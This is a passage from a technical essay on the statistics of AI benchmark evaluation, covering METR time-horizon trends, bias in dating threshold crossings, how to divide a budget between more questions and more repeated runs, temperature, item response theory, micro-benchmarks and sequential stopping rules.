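The date also depends on the kind of work the threshold covers. Kwa notes that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. With the 131-day doubling time, visual computer use would reach the same threshold in hours about two years after software. Equal steps in hours may also not be equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty. If horizons doubled steadily every 131 days, models would reach the 30-minute mark 14 months after the 3-minute mark, but Nguyen and Fithian's estimate suggests a much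 shorter gap.

### Errors that all models share

Kwa argues that the slope of the trend was always more important than the horizon of any one model. For example, the slope changes little whether GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was half a second or three seconds. Those two values differ by a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings, but about 13 to 15 doublings separate GPT-2 from Opus 4.5. Even a line drawn through only those two models would give a doubling time of 5.4 months using half a second and 6.5 months using three seconds. With many models in between, the effect is smaller.

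The slope is even better protected against errors that affect every model alike. Suppose the measured capability of model i is

a + r × tᵢ + S + eᵢ,

where tᵢ is its release date, S is an error common to all models and eᵢ is an error of its own. Adding S raises every point by the same amount, so the fitted line moves up without tilting. The estimate of r stays the same, while the estimated date of every crossing moves earlier by S/r. If people were slower on the tasks than METR's reference times imply, for instance, every horizon would be too short and every crossing date too late.

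Errors specific to each model do affect the slope, but they partly cancel. If 13 evenly spaced models over 21 months each had an independent error of 2 ECI points, the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 1 point a year. For a crossing in the middle of the period, the date estimated from the trend line would have a standard error of about two weeks. An error of 2 points shared by all the models would shift that date by more than seven weeks, however many models the evaluator tested.

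In November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested this on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Treating the human times as uncertain widens the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift crossing dates by about five months at 131 days per doubling. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would make each crossing about two months earlier. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

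An error that grows with task length is more serious, because longer tasks matter most for newer models. If experts overestimate how long the hardest tasks take people, recent progress will look faster than it was. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may also have given harder tasks to more capable people, a related bias that the public data can't test.

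The larger task suite did change the slope of the trend line. It lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The slope is therefore more reliable than the individual horizon estimates, but it still depends on the choice of tasks.

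### Past crossings and future ones

An accurate slope estimated from past models can still give a poor forecast. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results. All four fit about equally well, but they give very different dates for thresholds that models have not reached. The table shows the average predicted date and its 95% interval for three of the curves.

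| Assumed growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, speeding up | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

On the fourth curve, which levels off, models almost never reach either threshold. A member of METR's staff replied that some of the curves would probably fit results going back to 2019 badly. The updated essay included those results, and the four curves still fit about equally well.

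This objection is right about forecasts, but it doesn't affect the dates of past crossings, because the curves nearly coincide where there are data. Kwa concedes much of the objection. In one model of AI timelines, the date of the first automated coder ranges from 2028 to 2050, depending on how much faster than exponential the growth is.

Even with steady doubling, an error in the estimated doubling time shifts the predicted date more when the threshold is further away. A threshold ten doublings away is 3.6 years off if horizons double every 131 days and 4.5 years off if they double every 165. Kwa's long-run trend, with a doubling every six or seven months, reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. The November 2026 results point to a much earlier date. From a horizon of one 40-hour working week, two more doublings at 3.6 months each would reach 167 hours around mid-2027.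 More tasks would have made the earlier horizon estimates more precise but could not have shown that progress was about to speed up.

### Why the first apparent crossing tends to be too early

People often date a crossing by the first model to score above the threshold. This method is biased because every model still below the threshold has a chance of passing by luck.

Suppose ten models are each truly 5 points short of a threshold, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 5 points, as it would with 100 questions and scores near 50%. A model needs one standard error of luck to appear to pass, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten appears to pass is

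1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

The error in the date depends on how often developers release models. If the best true score rises by 2 points a month and one model at that level comes out each month, the first apparent pass is premature 58% of the time and comes about a month early on average. With four such models a month, it is premature 97% of the time and comes nearly three months early on average. The bias grows as more developers compete at the frontier, even if the benchmark stays the same.

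The ten models usually answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. This makes a false crossing less likely, but when one occurs, it tends to involve more models.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Chance that at least one of the ten appears to pass | Average number that appear to pass when any does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 16% | 10 |

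A correlation of 0.5 is the middle of the range that Anthropic found for frontier models. If several models pass at about the same time on the same questions, the questions may just have been easy, so one model's pass doesn't necessarily confirm another's. Repeated runs on those questions won't reveal the mistake, so the evaluator has to test the apparent winner again on new ones.

The simplest safeguard is to count a model as having passed only when its whole confidence interval lies above the threshold. With a standard error of 5 points, the pass mark is then 9.8 points above the threshold, and a model that is truly 5 points short must score almost three standard errors above its true level to pass. The chance that at least one of ten such models passes falls from 82% to about 1.5%. If all ten were exactly at the threshold, the chance would be 22% with independent errors. Correcting for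 ten tests raises the pass mark to 14 points above the threshold and lowers that chance to about 2.5%. The correction is stricter than necessary when the models share questions.

A strict rule dates the crossing too late instead of too early. In the example with one release a month, the first model to clear the 9.8-point mark comes out about four months after the true crossing. A range is better than a single date, as with the ECI thresholds above. It runs from the release of the first model whose interval reaches the threshold to that of the first model whose interval lies wholly above it. Adding questions narrows the range.

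A trend line gives a single date without relying on one lucky model, provided the evaluator doesn't choose the models by their scores. Epoch fits its line only to models that set a record when they came out. Some set those records partly by luck, so the line is probably slightly too high and crosses each threshold slightly too early.

Gaps in testing have the opposite effect. If nobody tested the first model to pass a threshold, the recorded date will be too late, however many questions the benchmark has. In May 2026, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

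## Dividing a budget between more questions and more runs per question

Most of the calculations so far use one run per question for each model. An evaluator with a budget of 2,000 runs could instead run 200 questions ten times each, or 50 questions 40 times each. Repeated runs average out the luck of single attempts, but they can't correct for a set of questions that happens to be easy or hard. They therefore help much more with some measurements than with others.

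### One model's score

Suppose a model attempts each of n questions K times, and its score is the average over all attempts. Let b be the between-question variance and w the within-question variance. On any one question, the share of successful runs differs from the model's true chance of success by some amount of luck. Averaging K independent runs divides the variance of that luck by K, so it contributes w/K. The true chance itself varies from question to question with variance b, however often the model runs. Averaging over n independent questions then divides the total by n:

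variance of the score = (b + w/K) / n.

Extra questions shrink both terms, while extra runs per question shrink only w/K. If the total number of runs is fixed, the luck of single attempts contributes w/(nK) however the evaluator divides the runs among questions. The other part, b/n, is smallest when n is largest. If new questions cost nothing, the best plan is to run as many questions as possible once each.

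In Miller's standard example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes b 1/12 and w 1/6. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. With 2,000 runs in total, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 questions run once, 2.2 points for 200 questions run ten times, and 4.2 points for 50 questions run 40 times.

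An evaluator who treats the 2,000 runs as 2,000 independent results will calculate 1.1 points for all three plans. For the 50-question plan, that is almost four times too small. In general, pooling the runs makes the standard error too small by a factor of

√( 1 + (K − 1) × b/(b + w) ).

This explains why pooling five runs made Zhou and colleagues' interval for new problems about half as wide as it should be. For their median model, b was 74% of the total, so the formula says the interval should be 2.0 times as wide as the pooled one. In their simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the true score for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

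Another mistake is to run the whole benchmark several times and use the spread of the scores as the error bar. Wang criticises the paper introducing Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for doing this. In the 50-question plan, the 40 scores would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so their average would have a standard error of 0.9 points as a measure of performance on those 50 questions. As a measure of performance on such questions in general, the average would have a standard error of 4.2 points.

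The correct method is to average the runs on each question, then calculate the standard error from the n averages as if each were a single result. The variance of these averages is already b + w/K, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate b and w separately.

### The difference between two models

When two models answer the same questions, each one's luck adds w/K to the variance of the difference, for a total of 2w/K. The question part depends on how far the models find the same questions hard. Let ρ be the correlation, across questions, between their true chances of success. If both models have the same b, the variance of the difference between their chances is b + b − 2ρb, or 2b(1 − ρ). Hence

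variance of the difference = (2b(1 − ρ) + 2w/K) / n.

This is Miller's paired formula with K runs, where ω² is the question part of the variance. If the models are very similar, that part is close to zero and most of the remaining variance is luck, which repeated runs can reduce. The table compares the three plans, assuming an even spread of difficulty and a correlation of 0.9.

| 2,000 runs per model | Standard error of one model's score | Standard error of the difference |
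|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 40 runs each | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 200 questions, 10 runs each | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 2,000 questions, 1 run each | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

For the same total number of runs, using 50 questions instead of 2,000 makes the error in one model's score 3.7 times as large, but the error in the difference between the two models' scores only 1.7 times as large. Repeated runs therefore help more with close comparisons than with thresholds. Ten runs on each of 200 questions give the same precision as one run on each of 500 questions for a threshold, and one run on each of 1,400 for this comparison.

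A correlation of 0.9 between two models' chances of success on each question is less extreme than it sounds. If difficulty is spread evenly, it produces a correlation of only 0.3 between the results of single runs, because luck hides much of the models' agreement. Anthropic reported a range of correlations for frontier models, and 0.3 is the bottom of that range.

The gain from more runs is smaller for less similar models, but still large. In Miller's example with 198 questions and a correlation of 0.5, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 12.9 points to 6.8. These figures correct an arithmetic error in the paper.

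### When new questions cost money

Writing a good question often costs far more than running one. Let c_q be the cost of a new question and c_g the cost of a run. Then n questions with K runs each cost n × (c_q + K × c_g), so for a fixed budget the variance of one model's score is proportional to

(b + w/K) × (c_q + K × c_g).

Multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on K. One is b × c_g × K, which grows with the number of runs, and the other is w × c_q / K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

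K = √( w × c_q / (b × c_g) ).

For a comparison, both models have to run each question, so a question costs c_q + 2K × c_g. The best number of runs per model is then

K = √( w × c_q / (2b(1 − ρ) × c_g) ).

Adding a second model doubles the run-to-run variance, but it also doubles the number of runs in each extra round. These effects cancel, so the only remaining change is that 2b(1 − ρ) replaces b. The two are equal when the correlation ρ is 0.5, so a comparison needs more runs per question than a single score only when ρ is above 0.5. At 0.9, it needs 2.2 times as many.

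| Cost of a new question | One model, most questions settled | One model, even spread | Two models, even spread, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| 10 runs | 2 | 4 or 5 | 10 |
| 100 runs | 6 | 14 | 32 |
| 1,000 runs | 18 or 19 | 45 | 100 |

The column for settled questions uses the median model in Zhou and colleagues' data, for which w was about a third of b. They say that repeating runs on their benchmark becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, the point at which the formula gives exactly one run per problem. But because runs come in whole numbers, the same figures imply that a second run is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

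The exact number of runs per problem matters little. Zhou and colleagues used five, which would be optimal if adding a problem used as much of the budget as about 88 runs. Compared with the optimal number of runs, five would widen the interval by 1.3% if adding a problem used ten times that much, and by 9% if it used a tenth as much.

Few developers publish what their questions cost. A LessWrong commenter, flying buttress, cites job postings in which Epoch AI offered $300 to $1,000 per FrontierMath problem, depending on quality. Including a project lead's pay, the commenter roughly estimates a total of $400,000 to $2 million for about 1,000 problems, or $400 to $2,000 each. This estimate is second-hand and assumes more problems than the benchmark has, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Based on figures from Bowyer and colleagues, labelling for the legal benchmark CUAD cost about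 $3,900 per contract.

If a problem costs $1,000 and a run costs $10, the ratio is 100, and the table recommends between 6 and 32 runs. This assumes the problem will be used to test only one model. A developer who expects to test 50 models can divide the problem's cost among them, which comes to $20 per model and lowers the ratio to 2. For a single score on mostly settled questions, the best number of runs then falls from six to one. Many runs per question are therefore worthwhile for expensive questions mainly when few models will be tested.

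### Two measurements that seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues concluded that repeating questions adds little precision on their 99 LeetCode programming problems. Compared with one run per question, more runs can reduce the variance of a score by a factor of at most 1 + w/b, where w is the variance between runs of the same question and b is the variance between questions. For the median model this factor was 1.34, so repetition could narrow its interval by at most 14%. The limit ranged from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

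Five runs already give the median model 11 of those 14 percentage points, so 396 extra runs helped about as much as running 25 extra problems once. Even with five runs, Zhou and colleagues could not separate most neighbouring pairs of models on the leaderboard. The three pairs they could separate were about 7 to 8 points apart, and they could not separate any pair with a gap of 5.5 points or less.

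Wang found that random variation between runs usually adds more error than the choice of questions, which makes repeated runs look very valuable. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to variation between runs. On HumanEval, averaging many runs cut the lead needed for statistical significance in a paired comparison from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

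The effect was strongest between two versions of a model that were trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified at many stages of training. The choice of questions accounted for only about a sixth of the noise in that comparison. With one run per question, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

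The main reason for the disagreement is that Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to one model's score, while Wang measured differences between models. Luck outweighs question choice in a difference when 2w is larger than 2b(1 − ρ), that is, when

ρ > 1 − w/b.

For the median model on the LeetCode problems, the right-hand side is about 0.66, so luck would dominate a comparison there too if the two models' success chances had a correlation above that. At a correlation of 0.9, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for the difference by 52%, but the interval for either score alone by only 14%.

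The models' settings also differed. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and Wang found that random variation between runs tends to dominate at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Any given model also solved most of the LeetCode problems either nearly every time or almost never. A benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty for the models would have more variation between runs to average out.

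Results on MMLU agree with the LeetCode limit for single scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) traced about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. Running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that put the same budget into new questions first. Once all 200 available questions were in use, the rest of that plan's budget went to rewording the prompts, which reduced the error more than plain repeats would have.

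### Finding the split with a small trial

An evaluator needs at least two runs of some questions to learn how much of the variance comes from luck. If the chance of success on a question is p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The within-question variance is therefore half the share of questions on which two runs disagree. Subtracting it from the total variance leaves the between-question variance.

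Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark's hardest tier, which has 48 problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight across both, so the results differed on four. That makes w 4/96, or 0.042, out of a total variance of 0.109. By this estimate, luck accounts for nearly 40% of the variance, even though the two scores were identical. The estimate is rough because there were few problems and the model had different software in each run.

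Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial of two or three runs. When they used such trials on half of the problems to estimate the factor 1 + w/b for the other half, the average error was about 0.2 to 0.3. That error is large compared with the factor's typical value of 1.34, so a trial can show whether repetition is worth considering but can't determine the best number of runs precisely.

Repeating only some questions can also be useful when the evaluator cares only about a fixed set. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench with five planned runs each. They want the average over all 4,400 runs but can do only 1,100. If they ran each task only once, they could not tell whether the other four runs would agree with the first. They therefore run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the two runs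 rarely disagree, the missing runs are unlikely to change the average much.

For 15 of 16 model configurations, this plan gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals apply only to those 880 tasks, so they don't include the error from choosing them instead of others.

### How evaluators use repeated runs

These formulas can be used to estimate how much METR gains by running each task six times. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest. Its average success rate is then about 50%. If its chances of success on the remaining third are spread evenly between 0 and 1, w is 0.056 and b is 0.194, and six runs per task make the interval 10% narrower than one run does. If its chance is 50%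 on every task in that third, six runs make the interval 15% narrower.

Six runs per task would be the best number for measuring a single score if a new task cost roughly 70 to 130 times as much as a run. That cost ratio is plausible when skilled professionals write the tasks and then spend hours attempting them, at least if the AI runs are cheap. Six runs per task help METR more when it compares similar models than when it measures a single score.

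The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs smaller benchmarks more times. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm runs the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond once, the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, and the 40 hardest problems of the science benchmark CritPt five times.

Artificial Analysis also tests models on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME contest, and its *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists top scores of 99.0%, 98.7% and 97.0%. A single run can't produce a score of 99.0%, because one mistake lowers it to 96.7%. Getting all three scores takes at least ten runs per problem. With ten, the scores would be 297, 296 and 291 right answers out of 300. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) note in *ReasonBENCH* that an earlier study of mathematical reasoning by Hochlehnert and colleagues typically used ten runs.

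The next table shows the precision of these plans for a model that averages 50%, with an even spread of difficulty.

| Benchmark | Questions and runs | Standard error | Standard error if the evaluator pools the runs | Limit with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 × 10 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points | 5.3 points |
| CritPt, hardest problems | 40 × 5 | 5.4 points | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |
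| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 × 3 | 4.6 points | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 × 1 | 1.6 points | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |

Running each AIME question ten times reduces the standard error of a model's score almost as much as repetition can. The standard error would still be more than three times that of HLE-Diamond, which uses 1,000 runs in total to AIME's 300. For two models with a correlation of 0.9, however, ten runs per question reduce the standard error of the difference on AIME from 10.8 points to 4.1. Repeating a 30-problem contest is therefore sensible for comparing similar models, but it does little to show how good one model is at contest mathematics in general.

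Running every question the same number of times also uses runs on questions whose results are already clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling where estimates are precise or stable enough. On an evaluation of 200 questions with ten planned runs each, the software removed 57% to 97% of the runs and reached equivalent overall conclusions.

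Sometimes repeated runs serve to raise the chance of finding a solution. Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem in its collection of unsolved mathematics problems, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026). One valid solution to a problem is enough there. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem per run has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in four runs.

The model with the higher average over many runs can be the less useful one. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, so B has the higher average. But if a user can check answers reliably, as with formal proofs, and can make many attempts, A will eventually solve every question and B will still solve only half. Before spending a budget on repeated runs, an evaluator should decide whether success per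 attempt or success within many attempts matters.

### Why a lower temperature is no substitute

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for repeated runs, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, a model picks its most likely next word every time, which seems to remove random variation from its answers.

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word, and its chances of being right are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if its chance was below 50%. The within-question variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one run stays at 1/4, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it. On 200 questions, repeated runs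 at the original temperature could lower the standard error from 3.5 percentage points towards 2.0, while at temperature zero it stays at 3.5.

The lower temperature can also change the score. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from one third to 1, it averages 67% at the original temperature. Three quarters of those chances are above 50%, so it scores 75% at temperature zero. Its ability hasn't changed, but it could pass a 70% threshold that it would have missed at the original temperature.

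Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness in practice either. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unaltered model at that setting, 1% to 3% of its results changed. Potatmitis and colleagues tested three ways of prompting a model to reason, on three benchmarks and at three temperatures. Scores varied about as much between runs at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases they varied more at zero. Possible causes include how providers batch requests and randomness in the prompting methods.

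Miller offers a better way to remove the luck of sampling when the model answers in one word without reasoning first. The evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct word as the score for the question. One run then gives the same precision as unlimited runs. Models that work through a problem before answering still need repeated runs.

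## Choosing the questions and stopping early

The calculations so far treat questions as interchangeable and fix their number in advance. Some questions are far more informative about a given model than others, so a test that uses those questions can be shorter. An evaluator can also often stop a test before the last question. Both methods help most with detecting thresholds and estimating one model's score, and least with ranking similar models.

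### How informative a question is

If a model is almost sure to solve a question, or almost sure to fail it, the result does little to show how capable the model is. Educational testers measure this with item response theory, a family of formulas that predict the chance of a right answer from the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty. In the simplest one, the Rasch formula, ability θ and difficulty b lie on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer is

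p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question at its level, a 73% chance if the question is 1 unit easier, and an 88% chance if it is 2 units easier.

A question is more informative if a small difference in ability changes the chance of success a lot, and less informative if the result is mostly luck. Statisticians define its information as the squared slope of the curve relating ability to the chance of success, divided by the variance of the result. In the Rasch formula, the slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so the information is p(1 − p) as well. Information is therefore highest when the model has a 50% chance of success. Results are noisiest there, but the curve is also steepest, and the slope has the larger effect because it is squared.

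The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. The last column of this table shows how many questions are needed to detect that a model is 0.2 units above a threshold, if every question is the stated distance from the threshold. Near 50%, 0.2 units is about 5 percentage points, so the top row matches the 785 questions found earlier for a 5-point excess.

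| Distance between question and model | Chance of success | Share of maximum information | Questions to detect a 0.2-unit excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 100% | 785 |
| 1 unit | 73% or 27% | 79% | 998 |
| 2 units | 88% or 12% | 42% | 1,869 |
| 3 units | 95% or 5% | 18% | 4,343 |

Many studies of AI benchmarks also give each question a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the chance of success, p, rises with ability. The question's information is then a² × p(1 − p). *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to select questions. When a model's ability matches the question's difficulty, a question with a discrimination of 2 carries four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1. When the model is 2 units away, the question with the higher discrimination carries about a third less information than the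 other.

### Where to place the difficulty

A threshold test only needs to be precise near the threshold, so its questions should have difficulties close to it. To rank models of very different abilities, a test must be precise across their whole range, and its questions must cover that range. The table uses the Rasch formula to compare two 100-question tests.

| Model's distance from the threshold | Standard error, all questions at the threshold | Standard error, questions spread from 3 units below to 3 above |
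|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 units | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 3 units | 0.47 | 0.35 |

A test would need about 166 spread-out questions to measure a model at the threshold as precisely as 100 concentrated questions do. The concentrated test is imprecise for a model 3 units above the threshold, but it can still show that the model is above the threshold, because the gap is more than 6 standard errors.

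The same imprecision would make a ranking unreliable. Suppose two strong models are 2.5 and 3.5 units above the threshold. The gap between them is 1.4 standard errors on the concentrated test and 2.0 on the spread-out test. If all 100 questions were 3 units above the threshold, the gap would be 3.4. A leaderboard for the best current models therefore needs questions at their level, and easy questions are useful only if weaker models also take the test.

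Choosing questions by difficulty changes what a percentage score means. A model exactly at the threshold scores 50% on the concentrated test, whatever it would score on the original benchmark. The evaluator therefore has to either set the threshold on the ability scale, the third meaning Wilcox distinguished for school tests, or convert the result back into an expected benchmark score. The questions should also keep the original mix of subjects, because a test of only medium-hard algebra questions would no longer measure mathematics in general.

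A benchmark meant to cover a range of difficulty can still leave gaps. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, rescale difficulty to run from 0 to 1 and measure the largest gap between neighbouring questions. Suppose a model improves only on problems within some stretch of difficulty. They prove that if the stretch is no wider than the largest gap, then in the worst case no test can detect the improvement more often than it raises a false alarm, however many times the evaluator runs each question. If the stretch is wider than the gap, the evaluator can detect the improvement with enough runs.

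If a benchmark has no questions with difficulty between 0.60 and 0.70, a model could go from failing every problem in that range to solving them all without any change in its score. The Rasch formula rules this out, because higher ability raises the chance of success on every question, including those on either side of the gap. Sun and colleagues themselves used a formula of this type to estimate the difficulty of questions in 25 benchmarks. Their result is therefore a good reason to fill large gaps when models improve at some difficulty levels but not others, and matters much less when they improve at all levels together.

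Sun and colleagues rewrote existing questions to a chosen difficulty and added three per benchmark, which reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps in difficulty by 21% to 39%. They also found that 10 of the 25 benchmarks were far from an even spread of difficulty. An uneven spread is a fault in a benchmark for varied models, but a threshold test ought to have one.

### One model's score from 100 questions

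Several research groups have tried to replace large benchmarks with small, selected subsets. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated models' scores on all of MMLU, roughly 14,000 questions, after running only 100 of them. They started from published results for 395 models and fitted an item response formula to the results of three quarters of them. They then sorted the questions into 100 clusters with similar fitted properties and took the question closest to the centre of each cluster, weighting it by the cluster's size. In the most accurate version, they also used the formula to predict how a model would answer the questions they had left out.

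The estimates differed from the full MMLU score by about 2 points on average, even when the tested models were newer than all the models used for fitting. For almost every model, the error was below 4 points. With 100 random questions and ordinary scoring, the average error for a model scoring near 50% would be about 4 points, so the method was roughly as accurate as using 400 random questions. *MetaEval*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, reports an average error of 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro from 2.5% of its questions, or about 300.

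Errors of this size are small enough for many threshold decisions. If a model would score 70% on the full benchmark, an estimate between 66% and 74% is enough to place it above 50%. But Polo and colleagues mainly estimated the scores of individual models, and good estimates of each score don't guarantee a good ranking. If two estimates have independent errors averaging 2 points, the standard error of their difference is about 3.5 points, and the models must differ by about 10 points for the gap to be detected reliably.

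However, the errors in two models' scores may not be independent, and an error that both scores share does not change the models' ranking. The average error in a score therefore does not reliably show how well a short test ranks models.

### Ranking models with very small subsets

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured the reliability of such rankings directly. They grouped pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark, in steps of half a point. For each size of gap, they counted how often a micro-benchmark, a very small subset that stands in for the full benchmark, put the better model ahead. Their minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest gap at which it did so at least 80% of the time.

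One study compared four ways of selecting questions, including the *tinyBenchmarks* method, with two kinds of random sampling. The subsets had 10 to 1,000 questions, except for the small science benchmark GPQA, where they had at most 200. In each of 50 trials, the researchers randomly divided the models into a group for selecting questions, usually of 300 models, and a group for testing the selection. They also split each benchmark in half to check the results on questions that had not been used for selection.

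| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Smallest gap that any method ranked reliably with 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10,631 | 366 | 3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 470 | 3.5 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 470 | 6 points |
| GPQA | 448 | 470 | 6.5 points |

These figures come from the paper's results section, but its abstract gives 4 points for BIG-Bench Hard. The best method with 10 questions was Anchor Points, which groups questions that earlier models answered with similar confidence and picks one from each group. Other methods needed much larger gaps. With 10 MMLU questions, *tinyBenchmarks* needed 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20.

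When two models were only 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time with 10 questions. Guessing would be right half the time. With 500 questions, many methods, including random sampling, ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time.

The advantage of careful selection disappeared as the subsets grew. With at least about 250 questions on the three larger benchmarks, or 200 on GPQA, random sampling did about as well as the other methods, and all of them could rank models 2 points apart. With 1,000 questions, Anchor Points was the worst method. Nearly half of its groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth held half of all the questions, so some selected questions represented very many others.

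Models of the same size are especially hard to rank because their scores are close. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models, but 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were within that distance. The overall correlation between two rankings can be high despite these failures, since most of it comes from pairs that are far apart and easy to order.

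Their standard is also much weaker than the one used for sample sizes here. Putting the better model ahead 80% of the time requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors instead of 2.8, so the stricter standard needs about 11 times as many questions for the same gap. With 250 random questions and scores near 50%, Wang's rule for paired comparisons implies that a 2.7-point gap is enough to rank two models correctly 80% of the time, but getting a significant result that often takes a gap of 8.9 points.

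Yauney and colleagues treat the full benchmark's ranking as correct, so a micro-benchmark can also reproduce an order that was due to luck. They checked this by using the half of the questions not seen during selection as the standard instead. This made almost no difference when they selected questions from a whole benchmark, but separate micro-benchmarks for each subject were somewhat less reliable.

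### Stopping when the result is clear

An evaluator can also save questions by checking the results along the way. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the threshold is 50% accuracy and the evaluator wants to detect a model at 70%. After each question, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far if the model is at 70% by their probability if it is at 50%. This ratio starts at 1. A right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

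For a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the model passes when the ratio reaches

0.80 / 0.05 = 16,

and the test ends without a pass when the ratio falls to

0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21.

Nine right answers in a row are enough for a pass, and four wrong answers in a row end the test. Otherwise the evaluator asks another question.

A one-sided, fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 37 questions, according to the exact binomial calculation. The sequential test needs fewer on average, whatever the model's true score, according to Wald's formulas.

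| Model's true score | Chance of passing | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 1% | 6 |
| 50% | 5% | 15 |
| 60% | 35% | 25 |
| 70% | 80% | 23 |
| 90% | over 99% | 11 |

The real averages are slightly higher, because the formulas ignore how far the last answer pushes the ratio past its limit. A single test can also run well beyond 37 questions, so the plan needs a maximum length and a rule for what happens when the test reaches it. At the stricter 2.5% false-pass rate of a two-sided test, a model at 70% needs about 30 questions on average, compared with 49 for a fixed test.

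The inverse-square rule still applies when a test can stop early. To detect a model at 52%, the sequential test needs about 2,400 questions on average, compared with about 3,900 for a fixed one-sided test. The share of questions saved is about the same as for a model at 70%, but the sequential test is still about 100 times as long.

The method can also compare two models on the same questions, if each disagreement counts as one result. If the better model wins 70% of the disagreements, the test takes 23 disagreements on average instead of 37. For models that disagree on a quarter of the questions, that is about 93 questions instead of 148.

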